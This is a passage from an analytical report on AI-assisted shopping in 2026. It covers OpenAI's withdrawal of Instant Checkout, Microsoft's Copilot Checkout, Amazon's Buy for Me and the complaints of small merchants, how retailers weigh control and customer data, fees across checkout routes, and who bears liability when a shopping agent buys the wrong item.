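Buying one item at a time caused another problem. Daniel Danker, who runs Walmart's AI work, told Wired that customers feared they would "receive five boxes" after buying five things separately. OpenAI had said in September that multi-item carts would come next, and ACP already let stores receive a list of items in one order. But multi-item carts in ChatGPT would have solved only part of the problem, because many customers already had goods in a Walmart cart, and ChatGPT would have needed access to their Walmart accounts to add to it.

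Account access mattered for loyalty programs too. In October 2025, an executive at a large specialty retailer gave Modern Retail a list of what Instant Checkout still needed:

- current stock levels
- coupons and promotions
- a way to collect customer data
- a connection to the store's loyalty program
- pickup in stores

Modern Retail concluded that the feature "never got there." A loyalty member who would pay more in ChatGPT than on the store's site has a good reason to leave the chat, however easy the payment is.

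Retailers also had reason to keep the checkout for themselves. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the market research company Circana, said that a retailer wants the chance to show customers its other products, and that without it the store becomes a mere supplier. This objection would remain even if OpenAI fixed every technical fault. Both the faults and the retailers' interests worked against checkout inside the chat, so the withdrawal doesn't show how many people would have used a version with full carts and loyalty prices.

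### Retailers' apps and store checkouts

Having their own apps gave retailers more control over what happens inside ChatGPT. Walmart's app, announced with the withdrawal, lets customers link their accounts, use loyalty benefits and pay through Walmart. Sephora's gives beauty advice and recognizes loyalty rewards. DoorDash's can turn a recipe into a shopping list. Etsy started work on its own app because it expected more control over the design than Instant Checkout's template allowed.

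Many of these apps do not take payment in the chat. Lowe's and Instacart send shoppers to their own websites to pay. Instacart chose this because a grocery order may contain dozens of items, and the store has to check prices and stock and offer substitutes. For these companies, OpenAI's statement that purchases would move into apps was only partly true, since shoppers found and chose products in the app but bought them on the company's website.

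ChatGPT had more than 300 apps by the end of March, but users had trouble finding them and partners had limited what the apps could do, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026). A retailer's app is also little help to a shopper who doesn't yet know which retailer she wants. Instant Checkout had put the "Buy" button beside products from different sellers, so she could choose the product first.

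On March 11, Shopify told merchants by email that people would soon be able to "complete purchases inside ChatGPT" and that it would turn the feature on by default. OpenAI clarified that its own checkout would not handle those sales, according to Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming 'inside ChatGPT' through agentic storefronts* (2026). Products would appear in the conversation, but shoppers would usually pay on the merchant's own site, which would open in the ChatGPT phone app's browser or in a new tab on a computer. Merchants didn't have to build an app.

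The phone version looks much like in-chat checkout to the shopper, who stays in the ChatGPT app. But the payment page belongs to the merchant and carries its branding, and the merchant can offer a discount code or suggest a second product there, as it would to any other visitor.

OpenAI expanded ACP's role in helping people find products. Stores could now use it to send promotions as well as product details, and Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had connected for this purpose by March 24. The change cost OpenAI a source of income. The Decoder reported that the company had been counting on commissions from in-chat sales and would probably have to rely more on advertising.

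### Which ChatGPT checkout was still working in November

Orders through ACP continued after the withdrawal. Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, tracks purchases that shopping agents place at the stores in its network. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) attributes 25 percent of those orders from September 1 to November 29 to ChatGPT and lists them as going through ACP. Another 3 percent came from ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that fills in the forms on a store's ordinary web pages.

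TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reported in March that OpenAI still offered Instant Checkout to "approved partners." The May edition of OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* repeated the offer and included an application form. By August OpenAI had removed the notice of this offer but kept the full instructions for taking orders through ChatGPT. OpenAI and Stripe also said in March that they would develop ACP for purchases inside retailers' apps.

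The most likely explanation is that OpenAI abandoned Instant Checkout as a general feature for stores but kept the ACP checkout running for some partners, and that some apps use it too. Forter doesn't separate the two. Shopify's new arrangement is a less likely source of these orders because the shopper pays on the merchant's own page. There is also no sign that OpenAI reopened Instant Checkout to everyone. In mid-November, Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) still said the company had quickly moved away from it.

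Forter's figure also fits the poor sales that retailers described in March. It is a share of orders placed by agents, which were rare a year earlier, and a quarter of a small number can still be disappointing for a company the size of Walmart. ChatGPT's share was falling too, and was 18 percent in the last week of November, when agents that use stores' ordinary web pages placed four-fifths of the orders.

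By then, OpenAI itself was moving toward store pages. On November 13 it launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet lets "dots," OpenAI's personal agents, buy things without seeing the user's card number. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). At launch, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro could use it.

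The wallet is still meant to take a shopper from a recommendation to a purchase, but it requires much less from stores. Instant Checkout required each store to build a connection and pass OpenAI's tests. With the wallet, an agent pays in a way that businesses can accept "with their existing systems," according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). But stores have to make sure that their websites don't block the agent and that their fraud checks don't reject its payments. This is a serious condition because some retailers have banned shopping agents from their sites.

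### What became of Copilot Checkout

Microsoft kept and expanded its checkout. Four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft's *Win across all three eras of the web* (2026) announced the expansion of Copilot Checkout to the company's mobile apps in the United States. Target customers could also link their accounts, so that loyalty program members could see their discounts and free shipping on the checkout page. This addressed one of retailers' main complaints about Instant Checkout, at least for one large store.

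Microsoft announced at the same time that it was "deepening catalog data to over 500,000 merchants." Catalog data helps Copilot show the right product at the right price, but it doesn't mean that shoppers can pay those merchants in the chat. In the same post, Shopify's Mani Fazeli described in-chat checkout as a service for "eligible sellers." Windows Central's *Checkout, right in the app?* took the announcement to mean that shoppers could use Copilot Checkout at half a million stores, which is more than Microsoft's wording supports.

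The company said in January that it was adopting ACP. By April it was also accepting product feeds in the format of Google's protocol, UCP.

Microsoft began to reorganize Copilot in the summer. In a memo, Jacob Andreou, the executive in charge, planned to combine the consumer and business apps and remove unwanted features, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Merges Enterprise and Consumer Copilot Apps* (2026). The cuts PYMNTS described were to workplace tools. Microsoft showed the combined app on September 25, and *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* (Herrera, 2026) reported that it was aimed at businesses. Microsoft kept shopping in Copilot, and in September it was still inviting merchants to join Copilot Checkout if they sold in English to buyers in the United States.

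Microsoft avoided some of OpenAI's problems. PayPal and Stripe could bring in stores that already used them, and Microsoft had its own Merchant Center for product data. From April, Shopify's catalog also gave Copilot current prices and stock levels. But OpenAI worked with Shopify and Stripe too, which limited Microsoft's advantage. Finkelstein's count of a dozen merchants, given two months after Copilot Checkout opened, covered AI tools in general. If it was accurate, automatic enrollment had put very few Shopify stores on sale in Copilot by then.

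Microsoft has given little evidence that it overcame the larger problem of people's reluctance to pay in a chat. The purchase figures it published at the launch came from August 2025, before Copilot Checkout existed. Microsoft also had fewer shoppers to persuade. In January, ChatGPT received about 68 percent of visits to AI chatbots on the web and Copilot less than 10 percent, according to Similarweb data that GeekWire cited.

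A slow start was less of a problem for Microsoft than for OpenAI. OpenAI needed new income and had planned to earn it from commissions, while Microsoft already had a large business selling cloud services and software to retailers. That may explain why Microsoft continued with in-chat checkout after OpenAI gave up on it as a general service, even without public evidence of strong sales.

Copilot isn't among the six agents Forter listed for the week of November 23, and those six agents' shares add up to 100 percent. Forter sees only the stores in its own network and may miss orders that reach them through PayPal or Shopify. It did record purchases through Google's checkout, which made up 2 percent of the total.

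## Amazon's case: one store, and an agent that buys elsewhere

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft run AI assistants but need stores to supply the goods, which Amazon already has. When it announced Buy for Me, Amazon said it offered 300 million products with fast, free delivery to members of Prime, its subscription program. It also holds its customers' addresses, card details and order histories. Amazon argues that an assistant that can use all of this gives shoppers the best help, and that outside agents do a worse job without it.

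Andy Jassy made this case to analysts on October 29, 2026. He said few customers did much shopping through outside agents because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly." According to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026), Jassy still expected Amazon to work with general assistants that shop at many stores, but he believed Amazon's own assistant would be the main one people used to shop at Amazon.

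Jassy's older complaint that outside agents show the wrong prices and delivery estimates is about a real problem. A delivery date depends on the customer's address, whether she has Prime, and which warehouse has the item, so an agent that reads the product page without logging in to her account can only guess the date.

However, Amazon could fix much of this by supporting UCP's functions for catalog lookups and account linking. It also blocks several outside agents from its store, which is one reason so few customers use them there. Amazon's argument about order history is harder to address with a shared protocol, because Amazon has little commercial reason to give that data to a competitor.

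### Alexa for Shopping

In May 2026 Amazon combined Rufus, which answered questions about products in the Amazon store, with Alexa+, the voice assistant on its Echo devices. The combined service, Alexa for Shopping, remembers what a customer said to either one. In an example from Amazon, a parent talks to an Echo about a school science fair and settles on a homemade volcano. The next day she asks the shopping app for "supplies for my science fair project," and it suggests what she needs for the volcano.

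The assistant can also act on standing instructions. A customer can tell it to add sunscreen to her cart if the price drops to $10 and she hasn't bought any in the last two months, or to buy an item once it reaches a price she has set. Customers had to click an icon to use Rufus, but the new assistant answers some searches in Amazon's main search bar by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

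Amazon kept adding to Alexa for Shopping in the fall. *Amazon adds over 100 Alexa for Shopping functions* (Walk-Morris, 2026) listed tools for managing subscriptions and resolving billing questions. *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon* (Tate, 2026) reported that Amazon had also begun inviting some US customers to shop by text message. *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (MobileSyrup, 2026) covered the assistant's initial rollout in Canada.

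Amazon says more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the 12 months to October, and Jassy said that its US users spend 50 percent more per order than other customers. The service has had its present name only since May, so the count almost certainly includes people who used Rufus. Since May, it may also include anyone who typed a question into the search bar, even if they didn't choose to use the assistant. The spending figure doesn't show that the assistant caused people to spend more. People probably ask for more help with a laptop than with a pack of batteries, so the orders they want help with would be larger anyway. The same problem affects an earlier Amazon claim, reported by Modern Retail, that Rufus users were 60 percent more likely to complete a purchase.

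Some outside evidence suggests that Amazon's assistant, Rufus, worked well. Fortune (2025) described a test in which Bloomberg asked several assistants to suggest a gift for a mother. Only Rufus asked about her interests and the price range before answering. When told that she liked classic films, it suggested a set of Spencer Tracy and Katharine Hepburn movies. But this was a single request, and Rufus did well by asking questions, which any assistant can do. The test provides little evidence about the value of Amazon's customer records, which are least useful when someone is buying for another person.

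### Shop Direct and Buy for Me

An assistant limited to Amazon's store can't help a customer who wants a brand that Amazon doesn't carry. Amanda Doerr, the Amazon vice president in charge of core shopping, told Retail Brew (2026) that an assistant focused on one store wouldn't be very useful. Amazon also had a competitive reason to worry about this limit. It had been ahead of Google in product search a few years earlier, but in a February 2026 Forrester survey, 71 percent of US online adults said they had used Google to search for products in the past month, compared with 54 percent for Amazon.

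Amazon responded by showing other stores' products in its own search results. It calls the program Shop Direct, and a button of the same name sends customers to the other store's website. Some of these products also have a Buy for Me button, which has Amazon's agent place the order.

Amazon announced its test of Buy for Me on April 3, 2025, according to both its own list of news and EcommerceBytes' *Shoppers Can Use Amazon App to Buy on Brands' Websites*. *The Checkout Wars* gives the launch date as February 2025, but it seems to have confused Buy for Me with Shop Direct, which began that month according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Program* (2026).

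| | Shop Direct button | Buy for Me button |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | February 2025 | April 3, 2025 |
| Where the shopper confirms the purchase | The other store's site | Amazon's checkout page |
| Who fills in the store's order form | The shopper | Amazon's agent |
| What the store learns about the shopper | Whatever its own site collects | Name, delivery address and an anonymous email address |
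| Who handles delivery and returns | The other store | The other store |

### How a Buy for Me order works

Suppose a customer searches Amazon for a small stationery brand that Amazon doesn't stock. In the program's first year, Amazon's software built the listing by copying the description, pictures and price from the brand's website, and Amazon reserved the right to modify them for display. According to GeekWire, the system also checks the brand's site to confirm that the item is in stock and the price is correct.

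The customer taps the listing and sees a product page inside the Amazon app. If she chooses Buy for Me, Amazon shows her its own checkout page, where she confirms the address, tax, shipping fee and payment method. So far she hasn't seen the brand's website.

Amazon's agent then goes to that website and completes the checkout. It is a browser agent, which means it uses a store's ordinary web pages as a person would. It runs on Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. The brand doesn't have to build a connection or support a protocol, so Amazon could include shops that had never heard of the program.

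The agent gives the brand's checkout the customer's name, address and payment details, which Amazon says it encrypts. But shop owners saw strings of random characters ending in "buyforme.amazon" in place of the customer's own email address. A shop can therefore send the parcel, but it can't use that email address to recognize the customer if she later buys from it directly. In UCP's sample order, by contrast, the store receives the buyer's own email address.

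The brand is the seller and handles delivery and returns, while the customer can track the order in the Amazon app. Amazon told The Verge at the launch that it took no cut of these purchases, so a shop pays less on such a sale than it would have under OpenAI's 4 percent fee. Amazon says it can't see customers' other orders from the brand, but it knows what they searched for in its app and which of the brand's products they bought there.

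### What went wrong for the small shops

The owners who complained in January 2026 objected mainly that Amazon had not asked them. Chua compared it to Airbnb listing someone's house without permission, and told Modern Retail that Amazon had "essentially turned us into drop shippers for them, against our will." A drop shipper is a supplier that ships goods sold under another company's name.

Another 187 merchants had filled out Chua's survey of affected businesses by midday on January 6, according to *Amazon AI tool blindsides merchants by offering products without their knowledge* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star. Their stores ran on several systems, including Shopify, WooCommerce and Squarespace, so the cause wasn't a setting in one company's software.

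Many of the practical problems arose because customers ordered from Amazon's copy of a shop instead of from the shop itself. One of Sarah Burzio's customers expected a softball-sized stress ball, which Burzio doesn't sell, and received her smaller one. Other customers ordered Christmas presents, got the wrong items and demanded refunds. When Burzio called Amazon, a representative asked for her seller account number. She had never had one, and the representative suggested opening an account and paying $39 a month for support.

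Chua had to cancel and refund several of the orders for goods she no longer sold. Nobody has established where the picture of trousers on her sticker listing came from. *The Checkout Wars* called such pictures AI-generated, but Amazon says it doesn't generate images of brands' products.

Some shops faced legal or financial risks as well:

- Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York, sells to retailers through a password-protected part of her website, where orders are exempt from sales tax. She managed to buy one of those wholesale products through Buy for Me. If ordinary shoppers did the same, she could owe tax on the sales.
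- Amanda Stewart stocks independent brands whose contracts forbid shops to resell their goods on Amazon. One of them contacted her after finding its products there, and she had to explain that she hadn't listed them.
- Shopify's system flagged some of Amazon's automated purchases as possible fraud, according to merchants who use it.

Amazon says it takes product information from public pages, but Gorin had a password on her site. Either the password protected less of the site than she thought, or Amazon's software collected more than it should have.

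Amazon removed shops whose owners asked to leave. Karla Hackman, a jeweler in Santa Fe, wrote to Amazon on a Saturday, and her pieces were gone by Tuesday. Amazon also removed Chua's products, though she said fragments of the listings remained, with jumbled titles full of search terms from her shop. Amazon's spokesperson, Maxine Tagay, didn't explain why the company had enrolled sellers without telling them.

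Amazon can make a reasonable defense of the Shop Direct button. For decades, search engines have shown shops' public pages without asking each owner, and most shops welcome the visitors. A customer who follows a link sees the shop's current price and stock before paying. That defense is much weaker for Buy for Me, because the shop has to fill or cancel an order based on a product page it didn't write. E-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail that the approach was "very unlike Amazon," which normally requires brands to apply, wait for an invitation or create their own listings.

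The shops also gained little from the arrangement. Stewart had about 16 orders from a catalog of 4,000 products between November and early January. For a shop that size, one angry supplier could easily cost it more than those sales brought in.

### From copied pages to product feeds

Amazon did not scale the program back after the complaints. On March 11, 2026, it announced that Shop Direct included more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants, with "tens of millions" available through Buy for Me. In November, Amazon had counted a little over 500,000 Buy for Me products, so their number had grown at least twentyfold in about four months.

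The same announcement addressed some causes of wrong orders. Merchants could now send Amazon a product feed through three catalog data distributors, Feedonomics, Salsify and CEDCommerce. The feed updates prices and stock in real time, so a shop that stops selling a sticker can tell Amazon directly instead of waiting for Amazon's software to detect the change.

Feeds gave merchants a way to join deliberately, but Amazon didn't promise to stop listing those who hadn't. It told merchants where they could opt out. Amazon gave the figure of 400,000 merchants on the day it opened the feeds, so few of them can have joined that way. The figure measures how many shops Amazon had listed, rather than how many had agreed.

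It also doesn't show that the shops benefited much. Amazon said it had referred customers to products in other stores "millions of times." Even ten million referrals would average only 25 per merchant, and Amazon didn't say how many led to a sale.

In November Amazon opened the Shop Direct Merchant Workspace, a free website where merchants can manage their own participation. According to *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026), a merchant creates an account, proves that it controls its website, and sends its catalog through a feed company or a direct connection to Amazon. It can then see which of its products are live. Merchants can leave at any time, and for now only US shoppers see the listings.

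This is a real improvement for owners such as Chua, who found out they were listed when orders came in. But the terms for joining give Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free license to use merchants' catalog data and create new works from it, according to *Amazon's Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* (Thompson, 2026). Unlike Google, Amazon stocks goods that compete with those merchants' products, and it can also see which outside products its customers look for.

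Chris Jones of PSE Consulting made a broader version of this point in Retail TouchPoints' *Google Adds New Agentic Shopping Features as OpenAI Pivots* (2026). He argued that retailers had treated the new technology as a way to work with AI companies and might overlook that it could let a competitor come between them and their customers.

### A stake in OpenAI, but no entry for its agents

On February 27, 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon. OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout the following week, and Amazon opened its product feeds a week after that. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* linked these events. The firm's analyst imagined Instant Checkout returning as an Amazon "Buy" button inside ChatGPT, or the two companies pooling their knowledge of shoppers.

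These were presented as guesses, and Amazon's later conduct gives them little support. By September it was working to block shopping agents from both OpenAI and Google, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The investment didn't get OpenAI's agents into Amazon's store, though it may still pay off for Amazon in other ways.

The agent in TechSpot's headline was Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September. Amazon asked Meta to leave Amazon's store out of the service, and Meta declined. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon then blocked Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency. Amazon had already sued Perplexity over a similar agent. The company says outside agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate."

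Amazon's critics point out that it didn't follow this rule with the small shops. Amazon could reply that the "buyforme.amazon" addresses identify its agent and that it removes any shop that objects. But the shops could object only after Amazon had listed them, and in many cases after its agent had placed an order. By contrast, Amazon expects other companies to respect its refusal before their agents enter its store.

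Amazon has been more welcoming to outside AI on the selling side. On September 23, days after the Muse dispute became public, it released a plugin that brings its advice and data for sellers into other AI tools. The first two are Amazon's own Quick assistant and, in a test version, Anthropic's Claude (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*). Sellers can use the plugin to run their Amazon businesses from Claude (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents*).

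The difference makes commercial sense. A seller who manages her stock through Claude still puts goods in Amazon's store, while a shopper who buys through an outside agent may never see Amazon's search results, recommendations or advertisements.

Amazon has a seat on UCP's Tech Council, but in November Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) still listed it among the retailers that block shopping agents. Jassy has given no date for working with these agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) found that most purchases people make with help from AI still end on Amazon's own website, so he is under little pressure to set one yet.

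## What retailers want, and what merchant-of-record status gives them

Few retailers can block outside agents, as Amazon does, and still count on shoppers to come to them. Most want their products to appear in AI assistants but fear becoming mere suppliers to the companies that run those assistants. Search Engine Journal's *Google's UCP Checkout Brings New Tradeoffs For Retailers* described an email from a retailer who worried, after Google announced its checkout, that customers would never visit the store, would see accessories from other sellers, and would lose their connection with the brand.

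Hotels have had a similar arrangement for decades. A guest who books through an online travel agency such as Expedia stays at the hotel and takes any complaints to its front desk. But she compared hotels on Expedia, and she may well start there next time. The hotel pays a commission, often 15 percent or more, to reach her. Fashion brands had a shorter experience of this with flash-sale sites such as Gilt. The brands supplied surplus stock, which Gilt sold to its own members at steep discounts for a day or two.

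Expedia now faces the same threat. Hospitality Today's *Expedia flags agentic AI as a competitive turning point* (2026) reports that the company's latest annual filing listed generative and agentic AI as competitive risks for the first time, partly because assistants could reduce travelers' direct contact with booking sites. Clayton Nelson, an Expedia vice president, told Modern Retail that travelers could plan a trip with AI and then "book directly with Expedia," much as hotels have long asked Expedia's customers to book directly with them.

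Many retailers want the assistant to help people find products and the store to take the order. Raina Moskowitz, chief executive of the wedding-planning company The Knot, defended this division by pointing to the company's "three decades of data," according to TechRepublic's *AI Drives More Retail Sales but Creates a Customer-Ownership Problem* (2026). But retailers have not agreed on how much of the order to let an assistant or agent handle.

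### How far retailers let assistants in

Walmart decided to put its own assistant, Sparky, inside other companies' assistants. In March 2026 Daniel Danker, who runs Walmart's AI work, called Instant Checkout "a very temporary moment in time." He said Sparky would be built into ChatGPT, Gemini "and anybody else that we ever integrate with" (Mishra, 2026, *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*).

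Suppose a shopper asks Gemini for a coffee maker and sees products from several stores. If she picks one from Walmart, the retailer's assistant, Sparky, takes over the basket, as PYMNTS reported in October. Walmart can then suggest filters. According to Forrester, Walmart also wanted Sparky to keep one lasting cart for each customer and let her earn and spend loyalty rewards.

Walmart's early results favor this design. Danker told Wired that shoppers bought products inside Instant Checkout at about a third of the rate for products that required a click to Walmart's site. In a pilot of Sparky inside ChatGPT, users bought at roughly 70 percent of the rate of people who went straight to Walmart.com, according to a Tech Buzz report that Forrester cited. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the two figures have different baselines and someone who opens Walmart's assistant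 has already shown an interest in Walmart.

Sparky also arrives late in the process. Gemini still decides whether the shopper sees Walmart's coffee maker at all.

Tapestry, which owns the handbag brands Coach and Kate Spade, sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout. These policies can be consistent, because Tapestry knows who is sending an order from Google and on what terms, while an agent that visits Coach's website could belong to anyone.

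QVC, the television shopping company, lets agents complete purchases. It has spent decades selling through cable and satellite services it doesn't own, so it may be more comfortable relying on another company to reach customers. A luxury brand has more to lose, because its shops and website are part of what persuades people to pay its prices.

Gap judged the assistants partly by how much control they left to the store. In March, its chief technology officer told CNBC that Google's UCP gave merchants more control over the shopping experience than OpenAI's ACP, though Gap was still testing its Gemini connection.

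Etsy's interest is more complicated because it is a marketplace, and its sellers already reach customers through it. Etsy wants more information from ChatGPT about what shoppers do before they buy. In Mishra's account, an Etsy spokesperson said that Instant Checkout mainly let the company see completed transactions, while an app could provide data earlier. When Etsy joined Copilot Checkout, its product chief, Rafe Colburn, said in Microsoft's announcement that sellers would appear in new places "without extra work." Sellers gain exposure, but the new data from an Etsy app inside ChatGPT would go to Etsy.

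### Shopify's place between small shops and assistants

A small shop can't build its own shopping assistant like Walmart's Sparky. But if it uses Shopify, it doesn't have to build a product feed for Copilot, because Shopify's catalog supplies the data in real time, according to The Keyword. Shopify also handles the order. Mani Fazeli, a Shopify vice president, called Copilot Checkout "the merchant's checkout powered by Shopify" in a statement that Retail TouchPoints quoted.

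Shopify has been much more open to outside agents than Amazon, which blocked Meta's Muse assistant while Shopify welcomed it. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) traces the split to how the companies make money. Amazon wants to keep people's attention so it can sell it to advertisers and suggest additional purchases. Shopify earns subscription fees from shops and takes a share of many of their payments, so it benefits from a sale wherever the shopper found the product.

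This gives Shopify a strong reason to increase its merchants' total sales, but much less reason to care where those sales happen. A $100 order through Gemini may be worth as much to Shopify as a $100 order on the shop's own site, but the shop loses a visit in which the customer might have looked at other goods.

Shopify also has bargaining power that small shops lack. It co-governs UCP and can negotiate with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on behalf of millions of merchants. But those merchants rely on Shopify's judgment about which assistants to join unless they change the default settings.

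### What the store controls, and what it doesn't

As merchant of record, a store sets the price, decides whether to accept the order, chooses the delivery options and writes the returns policy. In its answers to merchants' questions, Google says that the store's own terms and conditions cover a UCP purchase and that the shopper has to accept them during checkout. Microsoft tells stores that Copilot Checkout uses their existing systems for payment, fraud checks, tax and delivery.

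Each of these powers comes with responsibilities. Google requires the store to check whether an item is in stock and can be shipped to the customer's address. If the store's system fails to report that a lamp has sold out, the store has to explain the canceled order. The store is also responsible for tax, refunds and card disputes.

Merchant-of-record status doesn't entitle a store to a place in the assistant's recommendations. OpenAI (2026) reserved the right to remove or not display any product "at its sole discretion" in the terms it published in June for merchants that send it product feeds. The merchant promises to keep its product information "complete, correct and current" and agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if someone brings a claim over it. The terms cap OpenAI's liability to the merchant at $1,000. A shop that depended on ChatGPT for a third of its sales would have little recourse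 if OpenAI stopped showing its products in December.

Search engines don't promise stores a place in their results either, but when they listed a store, they usually sent the shopper to its own site, where it could try to sell her something else. In Search Engine Journal's example, a store's site can recommend a lens, a memory card and a case to a customer buying a camera. If she pays inside Google's AI Mode, the store depends on Google to provide a place for those suggestions.

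UCP's "embedded option" gives stores back some control over the design of the checkout by letting them keep what Handa and Gupta call a "fully customized checkout experience." This helps with the payment page but not with the earlier stage when the assistant compares products, and may present a handmade lamp and a factory-made one in the same format. A critic quoted by Digiday feared that products would become "interchangeable inputs," which assistants would rank by price, availability and reliable delivery.

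A store can therefore be fully responsible for a sale it did little to win. Legal responsibility depends on who sells the goods and takes the payment, near the end of the purchase. Assistants have most of their influence at the beginning, when the shopper is deciding what to consider, and the definition of a merchant of record doesn't cover that stage.

The arrangement also suits the assistants' owners. If Google were the merchant of record for lamps bought in Gemini, it would have to handle the tax, refunds and chargebacks on each sale. When the store keeps that status, Google avoids those duties and still chooses which lamps to show. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI therefore give up little by promising to leave the sale with retailers, though the promise is valuable to retailers, who would be worse off if an assistant took over the sale as well.

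Retailers' advisers disagree about how much this matters. In New Zealand, the Marketing Association's *Universal commerce protocol* likens UCP to a "pipe" that connects a store to shoppers without hollowing out its business. Retail TouchPoints' *Retailers Will Still Get the Sale. They May Lose Everything Else* (2026) makes the opposite case in its title. The pipe analogy is fair to the protocol but leaves out the AI assistant between the protocol and the shopper.

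### Who holds the customer's data

Google tells merchants that they retain "full ownership" of their customer relationships and data. It also keeps its own copy of each order until the user asks Google to delete it, and its privacy practices apply to the interaction that led to the purchase. If a shopper asks Gemini how to light a dark corner of her living room and then buys a lamp, Google and the store both have a record of the sale, but the store doesn't receive the conversation.

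A store that sells through Google receives the buyer's contact details, but the buyer can't yet choose at checkout whether to receive marketing messages. Google plans to add that option. Its absence matters more in Britain, where a store normally has to let customers refuse marketing when it collects their details, than in the United States, where it may generally email them until they opt out.

In January, Search Engine Journal listed three questions that Google had not answered:

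- Could stores limit checkout to certain products?
- Could they tell AI Mode orders apart from other sales?
- What would they learn about shoppers' behavior before a purchase?

Google has since settled the first two. Stores mark the products they want to include, and requests from Google carry a label that the store's computers can recognize. Google's answer to the third is much weaker, because its tool for comparing a brand's visibility with that of similar brands gives retailers far less information than visits to their own sites would.

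Microsoft made the broadest promise in January, telling stores that they owned the customer data. But under Copilot terms that took effect the previous October, shoppers authorized each merchant to give Microsoft information about them and their purchases (Microsoft, 2025). The promise and the terms don't conflict, because a store can own its customer records without being the only company that holds the information.

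OpenAI had promised to give stores only the data they needed to complete an order. Its feed terms also favor OpenAI, which may use merchants' catalogs to improve its services as well as to display their goods.

None of these terms gives the store the information it collects when people browse its own site. Sayali Patil, who works on AI infrastructure at Cisco, told Glossy that when an outside agent does the shopping, retailers no longer learn what the customer searched for, what she viewed or how long she lingered. If 200 people view a green lamp on the store's own site and none of them buys it, the store can see this and try a better photograph or a lower price. If they reject the lamp in a chat instead, the store may never know they considered it.

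### A $100 order by four routes

A small Shopify store that sells a $100 lamp pays about $3 for card processing, however the shopper checks out. OpenAI's 4 percent fee for in-chat checkout added another $4, while Shopify merchants paid no such fee on sales through Google's or Microsoft's assistants.

| Route | Who learns the shopper's email | Who sees the search that led to the sale | Fees on $100 | Who answers a dispute |
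|---|---|---|---|---|
| The store's own site | The store | The search engine, or the store if she searched there | About $3 | The store |
| In-chat checkout | The store and the assistant's operator | The assistant's operator | About $3, or $7 with OpenAI's fee | The store |
| Amazon's Buy for Me | Amazon (the store gets a substitute address) | Amazon | About $3 | The store |
| A browser agent | The agent's operator, and usually the store | The agent's operator | About $3 | The store |

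The store answers disputes in every case, and the fees differ by only $4. The larger differences are in what the store learns. Unlike Buy for Me, a browser agent usually gives the store the shopper's real address, but it makes visitor statistics harder to interpret. Glossy reported that retailers have to spend more time working out which visitors are people.

The table leaves out advertising, which can cost far more than any of these fees. Search Engine Journal describes a store that spends $30 on Google ads to win a customer who buys a $50 product. That can make sense if she also buys accessories or comes back later. If she pays on Google and the store can't sell her anything else, $30 may be too much. But a store that gets the order through an assistant without buying an ad saves the $30.

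### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

AI shopping agents often make mistakes. In the fall of 2026, Visa asked 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each made 15 shopping trips, and only 57 percent of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

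Suppose the shopper wanted a lamp that dims, and the $100 lamp doesn't. Who pays depends on where the mistake happened.

If the store's listing wrongly described the lamp as dimmable, the store is at fault. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act lets credit card holders dispute charges for goods that a seller didn't deliver as agreed. The card networks' rules also let the shopper's bank reverse the payment if the goods don't match their description.

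The situation is less clear if the listing was right but the assistant wrongly told the shopper that the lamp dims. The store delivered what it advertised, but she will probably complain to it anyway, because it charged her card and sent the receipt. Microsoft's terms also require buyers to take product disputes to the merchant, and they exclude any liability for Microsoft. A store that refunds her to keep her goodwill is unlikely to recover the money from the assistant's owner.

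A shopper can end up with the wrong product even when nobody gives false information. Suppose she wants a lamp that dims but doesn't say so, and the agent doesn't ask and buys one that doesn't. US law recognizes contracts that software makes on a person's behalf if its actions are legally attributable to that person, so the purchase is probably binding. She has no general federal right to return goods just because they don't suit her, so she depends on the store's returns policy. In the European Union and Britain, she could cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

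Microsoft's terms put this risk on the shopper, who is "solely responsible" for the results when Copilot carries out tasks for her. They also describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only," but a few months later Microsoft was advertising it to retailers as a way to turn conversations into sales.

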